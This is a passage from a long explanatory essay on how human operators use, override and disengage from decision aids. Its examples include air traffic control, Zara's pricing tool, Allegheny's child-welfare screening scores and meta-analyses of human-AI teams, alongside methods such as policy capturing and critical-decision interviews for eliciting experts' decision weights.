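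But the forecasters' starting point had also changed. Stuart, Market and colleagues report in *The Future of Humans in an Increasingly Automated Forecast Process* that the US National Weather Service had increasingly relied on computer models since the late 1990s to fill in the grid of values from which forecasters work. A forecaster who begins with a completed grid is much like a clinician who begins with a partly marked note. Either could become passive because so much of the work is already done, even if they would have done it the same way.

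The forecasters' account also describes how they felt, which may not match how they worked. Clinicians who said in surveys that they felt thorough had become less thorough. Conversely, a forecaster who feels passive may still check the model's output carefully.

### Is mismatch the cause?

People can disengage from automation even when it does exactly what they would have done. When a machine does most of a task, the person supervising it tends to lose track of what is happening and may eventually lose the skill to take over, which researchers call the out-of-the-loop problem. For example, the crew of the Royal Majesty followed the ship's navigation system off course without disagreeing with it.

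*Brittleness in the design of cooperative problem-solving systems* (Smith, McCoy and Layton, 1997) describes keeping a person "in the loop" to catch failures as the typical safeguard for systems whose designers cannot anticipate every situation. The pilots' results show that even a person who does much of the planning can miss a poor recommendation. Doing more of the work by hand can also lead to poor choices. One pilot in the drawing group chose the dangerous eastern route from Cheyenne without any suggestion from the computer, and another flew round the entire storm, using 24 per cent more fuel than the western route required.

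The available measurements mostly suggest that operators look more closely at advice when they notice it differs from what they expected, at least in the short term. If mismatch directly caused disengagement, they should spend less effort on such advice than on advice that matches their own approach. In MUFASA, controllers took longer over their colleagues' solutions than over their own, even when they rejected them. The pilots explored widely on the Albuquerque flight, where the recommendation broke one of their usual rules.

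Over months of use, however, operators may learn that examining recommendations closely is not worth the effort. Suppose examining a recommendation takes 10 seconds and replacing a poor decision with a better one saves 200 seconds of later work. Examining recommendations is then worthwhile only if it improves at least one decision in 20.

An operator gains very little from checking an aid's recommendations if they would end up accepting 98 out of 100, or rejecting 98 out of 100. Checking every one is worthwhile if they would accept half and reject half. By this reasoning, operators who almost always agree with the aid may start accepting its recommendations without checking them, while operators who persistently disagree with most of them may start ignoring the aid.

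Examining the advice is more worthwhile when mistakes are serious. If a poor decision wasted 2,000 seconds instead of 200, examining the advice would be worthwhile even if it helped only once in 200 times. But operators have to estimate these figures from experience. Those who have stopped reading the recommendations will not find out that an update has made them more useful, and those who accept everything may not discover an error until it causes harm.

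Controllers neglected URET's alerts, which fits this account, but the timing of the alerts, the separate screen and the controllers' training could also explain the neglect. Their behaviour therefore cannot show how much a difference in priorities mattered.

To test whether a mismatch makes operators disengage, researchers would need to vary an aid's accuracy and its priorities separately, and follow the same operators for weeks. If mismatched priorities have an effect of their own, operators should gradually examine less of the advice from an accurate aid with unfamiliar priorities than from an equally accurate aid that shares theirs. None of the experiments on pilots, clinicians or controllers made this comparison.

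Researchers have proposed remedies that do not depend on whether a mismatch makes operators disengage. Levy and colleagues suggest having people annotate a note themselves before a second person adds anything that only the software found. They also suggest planting some errors and telling people when they have accepted one. Layton and colleagues propose that a flight-planning tool show the best route in each direction, so that pilots have to compare routes and are more likely to ask what would happen if the forecast were wrong. They warn that pilots might then consider only the displayed routes and miss a better one, or fail to notice that one of the displayed routes is poor.

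## When the operator and the aid disagree, who is more often right?

Matching an aid's weights to those of its operators is a poor idea if the operators' weights are worse than the ones the aid would otherwise use. Psychologists have had reason to suspect that they are worse since 1954, when Paul Meehl reviewed about twenty comparisons between the predictions of clinicians or counsellors and those of simple statistical formulas. The predicted outcomes included students' grades and whether prisoners on parole would reoffend. In almost every comparison, the formula was at least as accurate.

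Robyn Dawes showed in the 1970s that a formula did not need carefully chosen weights to beat experts. If it included the right considerations and counted each in the right direction, equal weights usually beat the experts, and random weights beat them on average. When the considerations tend to point the same way, different weights rank most cases in much the same order.

One reason formulas do well is that people apply their own weights inconsistently. An officer who usually gives an aircraft's speed a weight of 0.2 might give it 0.4 for an hour after being alarmed by a fast one, while a formula gives the same case the same score every time. Researchers can separate this inconsistency from poor weighting with a method called bootstrapping. They infer the weights behind a person's past judgements, then replace the person with a formula that uses those weights. If the formula is more accurate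 than the person, the gain must come from consistency, because the weights are the same.

### How much does inconsistency cost?

Karelaia and Hogarth (2008), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, pooled studies of 249 tasks from roughly five decades. In these tasks, people judged an outcome from a set of cues, and researchers compared their judgements with the true values. The accuracy of the judgements, expressed as a correlation, breaks down as

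*r* = *G* × *R*ₑ × *R*ₛ + *C* × √(1 − *R*ₑ²) × √(1 − *R*ₛ²)

Here *G* is how well the person's weights match the best ones, *R*ₑ is how well the best weighted sum predicts the outcome, and *R*ₛ is how consistently the person applies their own weights. *C* measures valid judgement that a weighted sum misses, such as knowing that two cues are alarming only in combination. A bootstrapped formula is perfectly consistent but leaves out whatever *C* contributed, so its accuracy is *G* × *R*ₑ.

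The first four rows of this table are averages from the meta-analysis. The last two come from putting those averages into the equation, so they are rough estimates.

| | Experts | Novices |
|---|---|---|
| Match with the best weights (*G*) | 0.68 | 0.83 |
| Predictability of the task (*R*ₑ) | 0.74 | 0.81 |
| Consistency (*R*ₛ) | 0.83 | 0.79 |
| Judgement outside the weighted sum (*C*) | 0.17 | 0.03 |
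| Estimated accuracy of the person | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| Estimated accuracy of the bootstrapped formula | 0.50 | 0.67 |

Karelaia and Hogarth found that a formula using people's own weights did better on average than the people themselves in every subgroup they examined. The advantage was larger when people had less expertise: replacing them with the formula would raise the correlation between judgments and outcomes by about 0.13 for novices but only about 0.02 for experts. The advantage was also smaller when people had to work out the cues for themselves, as controllers and clinicians often do.

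Experts' lower match in the table partly reflects harder tasks. After allowing for this, Karelaia and Hogarth found that expertise made people more consistent but did not improve their weights. Practice did help people match the best weights. Information about how the task worked improved people's judgement, but there was no evidence that telling them the outcome of each case did. A controller who learns only that two aircraft passed safely may therefore keep a poor weight for years.

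These estimates have weaknesses. Karelaia and Hogarth acknowledge that a real test of bootstrapping needs cases other than those used to infer the weights. According to *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making*, a later review of 31 studies, earlier meta-analyses did not properly correct for problems such as measurement error, which may have distorted their results.

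This research also can't settle every disagreement between an operator and an aid. Parole boards can eventually find out who reoffended, but no later event shows which of four safe turns was best. A formula might predict the extra miles and fuel better than a controller can without settling how many extra miles are worth flying to avoid one more check.

### Overrides in retail

Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020), in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power*, studied a car spare-parts retailer whose merchants could override a data-driven tool. Overrides reduced profitability by 5.77 per cent. The loss came from products with mature or declining sales, while overrides increased profitability for products whose sales were still growing. A likely reason is that a new product has little sales history for a tool to learn from, so merchants, who may know things about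 the market that are not in the data, have more to add than they do with a mature product.

The fashion retailer Zara is a clearer example of operators whose weights differed from their tool's. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca (2023), in *Believing in Analytics*, studied the country managers who set Zara's prices in end-of-season sales. These managers used to cut a price when stock seemed likely to outlast the sale. They also merged price categories, which left them fewer decisions to make. Zara then introduced a tool that forecast demand and recommended the prices that would bring in the most revenue.

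Selling everything and earning the most are different aims. Suppose a shop has 100 coats and would sell 70 at €50 or all 100 at €30. The higher price brings in €3,500 and the lower one €3,000, so the shop earns more at €50 as long as storing or disposing of the 30 unsold coats costs less than €500.

In the winter sale of 2010, managers followed the recommended price in 61.0 per cent of cases in countries where Zara owned the stores, and in 46.4 per cent where a franchise did. They often cut prices that the tool recommended keeping. For each additional week that stock seemed likely to last, managers were about one percentage point more likely to depart from the recommendation. Where Zara owned the stores, each additional price category raised that likelihood by 2.6 points. Franchise managers were slightly more likely to follow the tool when they had more prices to set.

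The managers' pay rose with the revenue they generated, so they had good reason to share the tool's aim. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca conclude that managers were attached to their old method, in which stock was more visible than revenue. When Zara tested the tool in two countries in 2008, revenue from the sale rose by 5.8 per cent. That is good evidence that the tool's prices were better on average, although some of the managers' departures from them may still have been improvements.

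Zara tried to change managers' priorities by changing what the tool displayed. In 2011 it began showing managers their revenue relative to the full-price value of their initial stock, which had no detectable effect on whether they followed the tool. A year later it added each manager's own figure from the previous year for comparison. Franchise managers' adherence to the tool then rose by about 9.5 percentage points relative to that of managers of Zara's own stores. All countries received the changes at the same time, so this comparison is weaker than a randomised experiment. Revenue also improved between 2010 and 2013, but the researchers do not show that closer adherence caused it.

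### Child-welfare workers and a faulty score

A fault in Allegheny County's child-welfare screening tool showed what experienced workers do when an aid is wrong. In the version introduced in 2016, the score from 1 to 20 was the higher of two predictions, for removal from home and for another referral. If the prediction for removal reached 18, the tool flagged the call for investigation, and workers needed a supervisor's approval to decide otherwise. Because of the fault, the tool sometimes read parts of a family's record as zero and displayed the wrong score.

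De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, later recalculated the scores and compared them with those workers had seen. They analysed 11,802 referrals from before and after the tool's introduction, leaving out calls the law required the county to investigate. Most displayed scores were equal or close to the recalculated ones.

The workers used the tool. They investigated about 45 per cent of calls both before and after it was introduced, but afterwards they chose more of the high-scoring calls and fewer of the low-scoring ones. They also noticed many of the scores that were too low. Among calls with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60 per cent of those whose score should have been higher, compared with around 30 per cent of the others. More than half of the underestimated cases they investigated led the agency to provide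 services, compared with 15 per cent of the others.

They were worse at noticing scores that were too high. They overrode the flag, by not investigating the call, in 34 per cent of all flagged calls and 43 per cent of those flagged by mistake. An overridden flag was therefore about 1.26 times (43/34) as likely to be mistaken as flags overall. If 20 per cent of all flags were mistaken, for example, about 25 per cent of the overridden ones would be.

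A worker who overrode a correct flag may also have been right, because the caller's allegation and the child's immediate safety matter as well as the long-term risk. "Mistaken" here means only that the score differed when recalculated. Nobody visited the families whose calls the workers had screened out, so the records on services cannot show what the workers missed.

De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest two reasons why the workers did so well. They could hear the allegation and look up the original records, so a fault in the tool's data did not hide the family's history from them. They had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. The researchers say that workers who start with the score might not develop the same skill, and that this needs study.

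### Do people and AI do better together?

The faulty scores were an unusual case because the workers had better data than the tool. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) looked for a more general pattern in 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each measured the performance of people alone, an AI system alone, and the two together.

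People with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two working alone, people or AI. The shortfall was 0.27 on tasks in which people chose from a fixed set of options. Choosing the better performer after seeing the results makes the comparison slightly too demanding, because that performer may have been lucky, but this is unlikely to explain the whole shortfall.

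The results depended heavily on whether people or the AI performed better alone. The combination beat people alone by 0.46 standard deviations when people were better, but did worse than the AI alone by 0.54 when the AI was better. People made the final decision in more than 95 per cent of these systems, so much of this shortfall probably came from people rejecting good advice or changing it for the worse.

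Vaccaro and colleagues describe one experiment that used the same design for different tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55 per cent of the time, the AI alone 73 per cent, and the two together 69 per cent. In identifying birds, the figures were 81, 73 and 90 per cent.

Suppose that people and the AI made errors independently, and that the final answer was always wrong when both were wrong. In 100 hotel reviews, exactly one of the two would be right about 48 times. People would have reached the correct answer in 29 of those cases, while always following the AI would have been right in 33. In 100 bird pictures, exactly one would be right about 36 times, and people would have reached the correct answer in 31 of those. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI, which would help explain why the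 child-welfare workers could correct their tool.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone have since repeated their analysis for generative AI. For *AutoAnalysis* (2026), they had AI agents find and analyse 420 peer-reviewed papers. People with AI again did 0.53 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.35 worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. The second figure comes from only 54 experiments and shrinks to 0.20 without the outliers.

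The new analysis leaves out simple predictive models and rule-based aids, so the 2024 results are more relevant to most of the tools that controllers and call workers use. The researchers checked only small samples of the agents' work. Because peer review takes time, many of the experiments probably tested models older than those in use in late 2026. If newer models are better than people at more decisions, the earlier pattern suggests that people will more often do harm by changing the models' advice.

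The two analyses had different results for explanations. In the 2024 analysis, explanations made no significant difference to how well people and AI did together. In the 2026 analysis, people gained more from AI that explained its output, and people and AI also did better together when they handled different parts of a task. Vaccaro and colleagues call these comparisons exploratory, since experiments with explanations may have differed from the rest in other ways.

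### Do people reject advice because it comes from a machine?

Operators might reject advice just because a machine produced it. Psychologists call this algorithm aversion, and it is especially likely after someone has seen the machine make a mistake. In 2015, Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues reported experiments in which people predicted how well students would do on an MBA course. People who had seen an algorithm's predictions were less willing to rely on it, even when it had done better than a human. In 2018, the same group reported that people were more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its predictions, even slightly. De-Arteaga and colleagues summarise this work as showing that people will knowingly give up some accuracy for some control.

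Aversion to machine advice cannot alone explain the main result of MUFASA, the experiment that replayed controllers' own solutions to them. Controllers believed that all the advice came from a machine, yet they accepted their own solutions more often than their colleagues'. Aversion might explain some of the rejections in both groups of solutions. However, when Westin told five other controllers that some advice came from a colleague and some from a machine, they accepted almost all the advice attributed to each source.

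Zara's managers could change the tool's prices as much as they liked, and many still did not follow its advice, so freedom to adjust advice does not guarantee that people will use it. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca also cite studies in which people preferred an algorithm's advice to a person's. According to De-Arteaga and colleagues, researchers have mostly found aversion to algorithms in forecasting tasks, where even the best algorithm is sometimes wrong, and overreliance on them in diagnostic tasks, such as finding faults in a cockpit.

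Mismatch and aversion could also reinforce each other. A controller who sees the aid recommend a safe but unfamiliar turn may mistake the turn for an error and trust the aid less from then on. To separate the two effects, researchers would need to vary the aid's priorities, whether it had visibly made mistakes, and whether operators believed its advice came from a person.

### Should automation copy controllers?

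Kirwan and Flynn considered this question for CORA, the European tool modelled on controllers' strategies. Westin tabulates four of their arguments for copying controllers and four against.

Kirwan and Flynn's first argument for an aid that behaves like a good controller was that it would seem reasonable, and so earn trust and acceptance. MUFASA supports this, but the later MAHALO trials gave mixed results. Kirwan and Flynn also expected controllers to understand familiar solutions quickly. Controllers in MUFASA responded faster to their own solutions, but nobody tested whether they understood the reasons for them.

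Another argument was that controllers' strategies have stood the test of time. Long use is good evidence that a strategy is workable and safe, but not that it is the best available. Zara's managers also had an established method, but the tool earned more than their method did. Early trials of URET suggested that some of controllers' usual caution was unnecessary.

Kirwan and Flynn's last argument in favour, that controllers would more easily notice when such an aid had gone wrong, has the least support. It may hold when a malfunction produces a bizarre recommendation. But if the aid has the same blind spots as the controller, its mistakes will look sensible to the controller. The child-welfare workers caught errors because they had other sources of information, and there is no sign that the score resembled their own reasoning.

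The research on bootstrapping bears on two of the objections. One, that automation based on controllers' strategies offers no advantage over the controllers, is wrong in principle because a formula can apply a person's own weights more consistently than the person does, though for experts the gain may be very small. The other, that the aid would repeat controllers' mistakes, is partly right. The aid would repeat mistakes that come from poor weights, so a tool that copied Zara's managers would have cut prices too early in every country, every week. It would not repeat mistakes that come from applying good weights inconsistently.

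Kirwan and Flynn also warned that controllers might differ too much for one strategy to suit them all. The evidence supports this for details such as the direction and size of a turn, which vary even for the same controller. The evidence is weaker for the broad type of solution, because most controllers agree on it when one type clearly suits the conflict. Kirwan and Flynn's remaining objection is that experts cannot readily explain their expertise. This is a problem for designers who rely on interviews, but they can avoid it by inferring weights from past decisions instead, if they have enough decisions to work from.

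### When does an override carry information?

To judge how likely it is that overridden advice was poor, we need to know how often operators override sound advice as well as poor advice. Suppose an aid gives poor advice in 10 per cent of cases, and an operator overrides 60 per cent of the poor recommendations and 10 per cent of the sound ones. In 1,000 cases, the operator will override 60 poor recommendations and 90 sound ones, so only 40 per cent of the overridden recommendations will be poor.

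These overrides would still help overall if the operator's alternatives are good and replacing poor advice gains, on average, more than 1.5 times what replacing sound advice loses. That threshold is easy to meet when poor advice could lead to a collision and an unnecessary override adds a few miles of flying. It would be harder to meet at Zara, where both kinds of mistake reduce revenue.

| | Overrides of poor advice | Overrides of sound advice | Share of overrides in which the advice was poor |
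|---|---|---|---|
| The original case | 60 | 90 | 40% |
| The aid improves, with poor advice in 5% of cases | 30 | 95 | 24% |
| The operator overrides only 2% of sound advice | 60 | 18 | 77% |

When an aid improves and its operators keep working as before, their overrides become less informative. An organisation that assessed overrides when it introduced an aid would therefore need to reassess them after a major update.

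Operators are most likely to override selectively when they have information that the aid lacks, such as what a caller has just alleged or how customers are reacting to a new product. It also helps if they can check the aid's data independently and are good at the task without the aid. These conditions give operators a way to tell poor advice from sound, but they don't guarantee that a particular override is correct.

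Overrides are weaker evidence about the quality of the advice when other factors influence them. Where Zara owned the stores, managers departed from the tool more often when they had more prices to set, which suggests workload rather than special knowledge. Overrides can also reflect prejudice. A 2019 study of bail decisions in Kentucky found that judges overrode low and moderate risk scores more often for black defendants than for white ones. De-Arteaga and colleagues, who cite that study, found no comparable racial difference in how far Allegheny's workers followed their tool.

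Designers can learn what operators value from a consistent pattern of overrides, even when it doesn't show that the advice was wrong. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca mention several projects, including one on packing in warehouses, in which researchers improved an algorithm after learning why its users departed from it. At Zara, the pattern revealed a concern with unsold stock, which the company could judge against revenue, a measure everyone had reason to care about. Air traffic control has no such common measure. If controllers keep replacing a turn that saves fuel with one that needs fewer checks, fuel records will show how much extra fuel is burned, but not whether the lighter monitoring is worth it.

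## Can experts tell designers how they decide?

Experts can tell designers a lot about how they decide, but they also leave a lot out without noticing. Researchers at the University of Southern California measured these omissions in surgeons in *The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations* (2014). They filmed three experts teaching a cricothyrotomy, an emergency procedure that opens the airway through the front of the neck, and compared what the experts said with a list of 46 steps they had compiled from detailed interviews with three other surgeons.

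| Kind of step | Number on the list | Average number left out |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical knowledge | 14 | 10 (71%) |
| Actions | 27 | 14 (51%) |
| Decisions | 5 | 3.6 (73%) |

Altogether, the experts left out about 60 per cent of the steps. They explained how to carry out an action only 13 per cent of the time. When the researchers later interviewed them about the same procedure, the experts described an average of 20 steps unprompted and 31 after prompting. A designer who interviewed one surgeon this carefully would still have missed about a third of the steps.

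These averages come from only three people, and the list of steps is imperfect. A surgeon who does the procedure slightly differently will seem to have forgotten a step, and a step that every surgeon does without thinking may be missing from the list. Still, the pattern is not limited to this procedure. Clark, Pugh and colleagues (2012) note in *The Use of Cognitive Task Analysis to Improve Instructional Descriptions of Procedures* that experts in a variety of fields often omit critical information about their judgements and decisions. This is a problem for designers of decision aids, because filming an expert does not show the reasons for each decision.

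### Stated weights and used weights

An expert can also give a complete answer that is wrong. In a 1971 review of research on judgement, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein compared the weights people said they used with the weights that best fitted their judgements. They concluded that people overestimate how much they rely on minor considerations and underestimate how much they rely on a few major ones. Someone who remembers considering fuel on several occasions may not realise how rarely it changed the decision.

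Klein and MacGregor (1988), in *Knowledge Elicitation of Recognition-Primed Decision Making*, warn that experts may misrepresent their reasoning if they have to describe it in unfamiliar terms. Their example is a diagnostician who has to explain a diagnosis as a fault tree, a branching diagram of possible causes. Asking experts for numerical weights could have the same effect, since a controller can say that monitoring is 40 per cent of a decision without ever having thought of it that way.

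Designers can try to avoid these problems by asking experts about particular decisions instead of general habits, or by working out the weights from the decisions experts make.

### An interview about one incident

Cognitive task analysis is a family of methods for finding out the knowledge and reasoning behind skilled work. One of them, the critical decision method, came out of Klein's research on fire commanders. The interviewer asks about a single incident, ideally an unusual one that the expert handled well because of experience. Klein and MacGregor explain that experts handle routine cases so automatically that they have little to say about them, while in a completely new situation they are effectively novices.

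The version of the interview for city fire officers takes about two hours. The interviewer asks briefly about the officer's career, then asks about the most recent fire that was challenging to command. Incidents that involved mistakes are especially useful. The researchers usually look for an incident from the previous three months, although they found that people remember such events well for more than a year. One chief described a tanker fire from 18 months earlier.

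The officer first tells the whole story with as little interruption as possible. In this case, the dispatcher had given the wrong location, but the chief saw a column of black smoke over the motorway and drove towards it. He found a tanker on its side, split lengthwise and burning, with a second tanker about 50 feet away. He was relieved that the burning tanker had not split in half, which would have made an explosion more likely. The driver told him it was fully loaded with jet fuel. The chief called for a rescue unit, for police to stop the traffic and for a unit that could spray foam, and he kept his crews back until they had set up streams of water to protect themselves. He thought the fire was more or less under control when a storm sewer exploded behind him, because burning fuel had got into the sewers. He realised he could not manage both problems, so he called another alarm and put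 the next chief who arrived in charge of the sewers.

The interviewer then goes through the story again with the officer and builds a timeline, which may help the officer remember more. The order of events and the gaps between them matter more than the exact times. *Critical Incident Technique*, guidance from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, recommends recording what the person thought and perceived at each point as well as physical events such as alarms.

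Next, the interviewer picks out the decision points, such as keeping the crews back, where the officer could have done something else. For each one, the interviewer asks what the officer was trying to achieve, what information he had, where it came from and how much he trusted it. The chief's account already covers some of this. He wanted to protect his crews, and he could see that the fire was intense but burning straight up and unlikely to spread much. The remaining danger was that the tanker's smaller fuel tanks would explode.

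His account mentions no alternatives, so the interviewer asks what else he considered and how he chose. An expert who acts on recognition may honestly reply that he considered nothing else. The interview guide therefore also asks how a less experienced officer might have acted, which lets the chief describe an alternative without pretending he had considered it. In a study of wildfire commanders, researchers found it useful to ask what might have happened if the commander had not acted, because the answers revealed what the commander had expected.

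Finally, the interviewer asks how the officer's understanding of the situation changed. New information sometimes adds detail to a goal and sometimes replaces it with another. The exploding sewer, for example, changed what the chief believed he could handle alone.

A designer would learn from this interview that the direction of a split in a tanker matters, and could then check whether a proposed aid would have that information. An interview like this may also persuade an organisation not to build a system at all. Klein and MacGregor describe a sponsor who was considering an expert system (software that applies rules drawn from experts) to do the work of data analysts. The sponsor abandoned the project after reading short case studies of how the analysts worked.

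The method relies on memory, which favours vivid events. Klein and MacGregor found it particularly hard to recover the cues behind decisions that experts had made by recognition, which are the decisions the method is meant to explain. They also acknowledge that "why" questions can lead people to give reasons unrelated to what they were thinking. Their main evidence that the accounts are accurate is that the experts were pleased with them, but an expert could also be pleased with a flattering account that left out many of the cues.

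Video can reduce how much experts have to remember. For *Dissecting cardiac surgery*, researchers showed nine experts clips of coronary bypass operations and interviewed them about what was happening. They identified 33 decision points, 43 pitfalls, 38 strategies and 23 critical communications. This list gives designers plenty of detail, but the counts don't show how many items the experts missed.

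None of these interviews shows how much weight the expert gave each cue. The chief's account shows that the load and the direction of the flames both mattered, but not which he would have prioritized if they had pointed to different decisions.

### Working out the weights from decisions

Policy capturing is the general name for inferring a person's weights from their decisions, as researchers do in the first step of bootstrapping. In its standard form, the expert gives each case a rating, and the researcher fits the equation

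*J* = *b*₀ + *b*₁*x*₁ + *b*₂*x*₂ + … + *b*ₖ*x*ₖ + *e*

Here *J* is the expert's rating of a case, *x*₁ to *x*ₖ are the values of the cues in that case, and *b*₁ to *b*ₖ are the weights. The constant *b*₀ adjusts for how high the expert's ratings generally are, and *e* is the error, the part of the rating that the weighted sum doesn't explain. The researcher chooses the weights that minimize the sum of the squared errors.

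In an invented example, a naval officer rates from 0 to 10 how urgently each of eight radar contacts needs attention. Each contact scores either 2 or 8 for speed, for closeness and for doubt about its identity, and the eight contacts cover every combination.

| Contact | Speed | Closeness | Doubt | Officer's rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 8 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 2 | 8 | 2 | 3 |
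| 4 | 8 | 8 | 2 | 4 |
| 5 | 2 | 2 | 8 | 6 |
| 6 | 8 | 2 | 8 | 7 |
| 7 | 2 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |

Because the cases are balanced in this way, we can calculate the weights by hand. The officer's average rating is 7.25 for the four contacts with high doubt and 3 for the four with low doubt. Increasing doubt by 6 points therefore raises the rating by 4.25, or about 0.71 per point. The same calculation for the other cues gives the third row of the table below. We then divide each of those figures by their total, so that the weights add up to 1 and we can compare them with the weights the officer stated beforehand.

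| | Speed | Closeness | Doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average rating when the cue is high | 5.50 | 5.75 | 7.25 |
| Average rating when the cue is low | 4.75 | 4.50 | 3.00 |
| Rise in rating per point | 0.13 | 0.21 | 0.71 |
| Weight the officer used | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.68 |
| Weight the officer stated | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.40 |

The officer claims to weigh the three cues fairly evenly but judges mostly by doubt. Slovic and Lichtenstein described this kind of error.

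Two new contacts appear. One is fast, close and fairly well identified, with scores of 9, 8 and 3. The other is slow, further away and hard to identify, with scores of 3, 4 and 8. With the officer's stated weights, the first contact scores 6.3 and the second 5.3. With the weights the officer actually uses, the first scores 4.7 and the second 6.6. An aid built from the interview would recommend the first contact, and the officer would probably disagree, even though the designer had done what the officer asked.

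The weights the officer uses in practice may not always be the right ones for the designer to adopt, because the officer may believe that speed should count for more and have slipped into neglecting it. Showing the officer both sets of weights, along with two contacts that the sets rank differently, would at least reveal whether the officer described the weights wrongly or has a habit they would like to change.

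Real records rarely have such balanced cases. If every contact scores the same for speed as for closeness, researchers cannot separate the effects of the two cues. The combined weight of 0.32 might belong entirely to speed, entirely to closeness, or to any mixture. Researchers can avoid this by inventing cases, but experts may find some of the combinations absurd and judge them differently from real ones. With only eight cases, one careless rating could also noticeably change the weights, so a real study would need far more.

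Even good estimates of cue weights may not carry over to a new display. Birnbaum (1976) found that a cue had less effect on people's predictions when more cues were available, so its weight was not fixed. An aid that shows operators an additional cue may therefore change how much weight they give the others. Klein and MacGregor also point out that an equation can predict someone's judgements well without describing the thinking that produced them.

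### Why can a model of a person beat the person?

A weighted sum assumes that a high score on one cue can make up for a low score on another, but experts don't always decide that way. An officer might treat any aircraft that answers the identification signal as friendly without checking anything else, and check the speed and course of those that don't answer. A decision tree can represent this kind of rule as a series of questions, each depending on the previous answer.

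Daniel Lafond and colleagues tested decision trees on people classifying contacts in a simulated naval air defence task. They built the trees with C4.5, an algorithm that finds the question that best separates a person's different answers, divides the cases accordingly, and repeats the search within each group. *Linear Versus Non-Linear Policy Capturing in a Dynamic Classification Task* (Lafond, Roberge-Valliere and colleagues, 2015) reports that the trees fitted individuals' decisions better than regression did, and also better predicted decisions the algorithm had not seen. The complexity of a person's tree was correlated with their response times, which is some evidence that the trees reflected how people were deciding.

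Vallières, Lafond and colleagues (2015) report in *Capturing Non-linear Judgment Policies Using Decision Tree Models of Classification Behavior* that the trees also classified contacts more accurately than the people whose decisions they were built from. The team later described the improvement as a threefold reduction in errors.

Like a bootstrapped formula, a tree applies a person's rule more consistently than the person does, because random slips are usually a minority in each branch and the algorithm goes with the majority. An officer might classify contacts as hostile or not using a rule that is right for 95 contacts out of 100, but contradict the rule 15 per cent of the time through tiredness or distraction. The officer will then be right about 81.5 per cent of the time, counting the few slips that correct a failure of the rule. A tree that has recovered the rule will be right 95 per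 cent of the time.

The tree will still copy any misjudgement the officer makes consistently. If the officer sometimes departs from the rule because of something heard on the radio, the algorithm will count those good decisions as errors. The naval result is much larger than the gain that Karelaia and Hogarth's averages imply for experts, so designers should not expect a threefold reduction elsewhere.

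### Learning from near misses

In *Cognitive shadow*, Lafond, Tremblay and Banbury (2013) proposed running a model of a person's decisions alongside the person rather than replacing them. The model would point out decisions that depart from their usual pattern, since these are more likely to be errors. This requires a good model of each individual, which can take many decisions to build.

Ramon Alaman, Lafond and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Counterfactual for AI-Assisted Decision Support*, tried to get more information from each decision. Their 44 participants, university students and staff, imagined flying an aircraft towards bad weather. They could stay on course, go round the storm on either side or fly over it. They had to avoid the most dangerous area and have enough fuel, but could otherwise decide how to trade fuel against distance from the storm.

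After 130 ordinary choices, participants made 20 more in which they also picked their second-best option and changed one feature, such as its fuel consumption, until they preferred it to their first choice. Knowing that someone would switch to a longer route if it used slightly less fuel should reveal more about their priorities than another easy choice. For half of the participants, the researchers trained the model on these edited cases instead of the last 20 ordinary ones. They then compared the model's predictions with 20 new decisions, and participants saw a recommendation whenever its prediction differed from their choice.

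| | Ordinary cases only | With edited cases |
|---|---|---|
| Model agreed with the participant's first choice | 71.8% | 58.9% |
| Model agreed with the participant's final choice | 85.9% | 72.3% |

The edited cases seem to have made the models worse. However, when the researchers built both kinds of model for every participant, the gap shrank to 3.9 percentage points (67.5 against 63.6 per cent) and was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.06). Much of the original difference may therefore have come from differences between the people in each group.

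The technique worked better for participants who made small edits, which kept the edited case close to the point where they would change their minds. The correlation between average edit size and model improvement was −0.34. This is a reasonable lead for designers, but participants chose how much to edit, and those who made small, careful changes may have been more consistent, making their decisions easier to learn from.

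With ordinary cases only, the model disagreed with 28.2 per cent of participants' first choices, and participants switched to its recommendation in about half of those cases. A developer who looked only at final choices would conclude that the model had captured the participants' priorities about 86 per cent of the time, but that figure includes decisions that participants changed after seeing its recommendation. Participants did not have to be pilots, and a pilot with thousands of hours of experience might have been less likely to switch.

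A language model could conduct the interviews instead, and could ask hundreds of operators the same questions about incidents at little cost. But it would still be collecting experts' own accounts of how they decide, which omit some factors and misjudge the weight of others. Designers would need to compare the answers with the same experts' decisions before using them to build an aid.

### What if the experts disagree?

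Choosing which experts to ask is difficult. Klein and MacGregor note that the best experts may be too busy or too reserved for long interviews, and that rank and years of service don't always reflect ability. Experts may also avoid disagreeing with each other in public for professional reasons, so a designer who brings six controllers together and hears no objections has learned little about whether they decide in the same way. Recording each controller's decisions separately before the group meets is safer.

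The simplest measure of disagreement is how often two experts make the same choice in the same cases. This can look high just because one choice is common. If two controllers each act immediately in 80 per cent of cases and wait in the rest, they will agree 68 per cent of the time even if their decisions are unrelated. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, corrects for this:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

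Here *p*ₒ is the observed rate of agreement and *p*ₑ is the rate expected by chance. If these two controllers agree in 74 per cent of cases, kappa is 0.06 divided by 0.32, or only about 0.19, because most of that agreement would be expected by chance.

Experts also disagree with themselves, as controllers did about the details of repeated conflicts, so designers should give each expert some of the same cases twice. If two experts each make their own usual choice between two options 90 per cent of the time, each will agree with their own earlier answer in 82 per cent of cases. If their usual choices are also the same, they will agree with each other about as often, and the remaining disagreement would be no reason to build two versions of the aid. If they agreed with each other in only 60 per cent of cases, their usual choices would have to differ in about a third of all cases.

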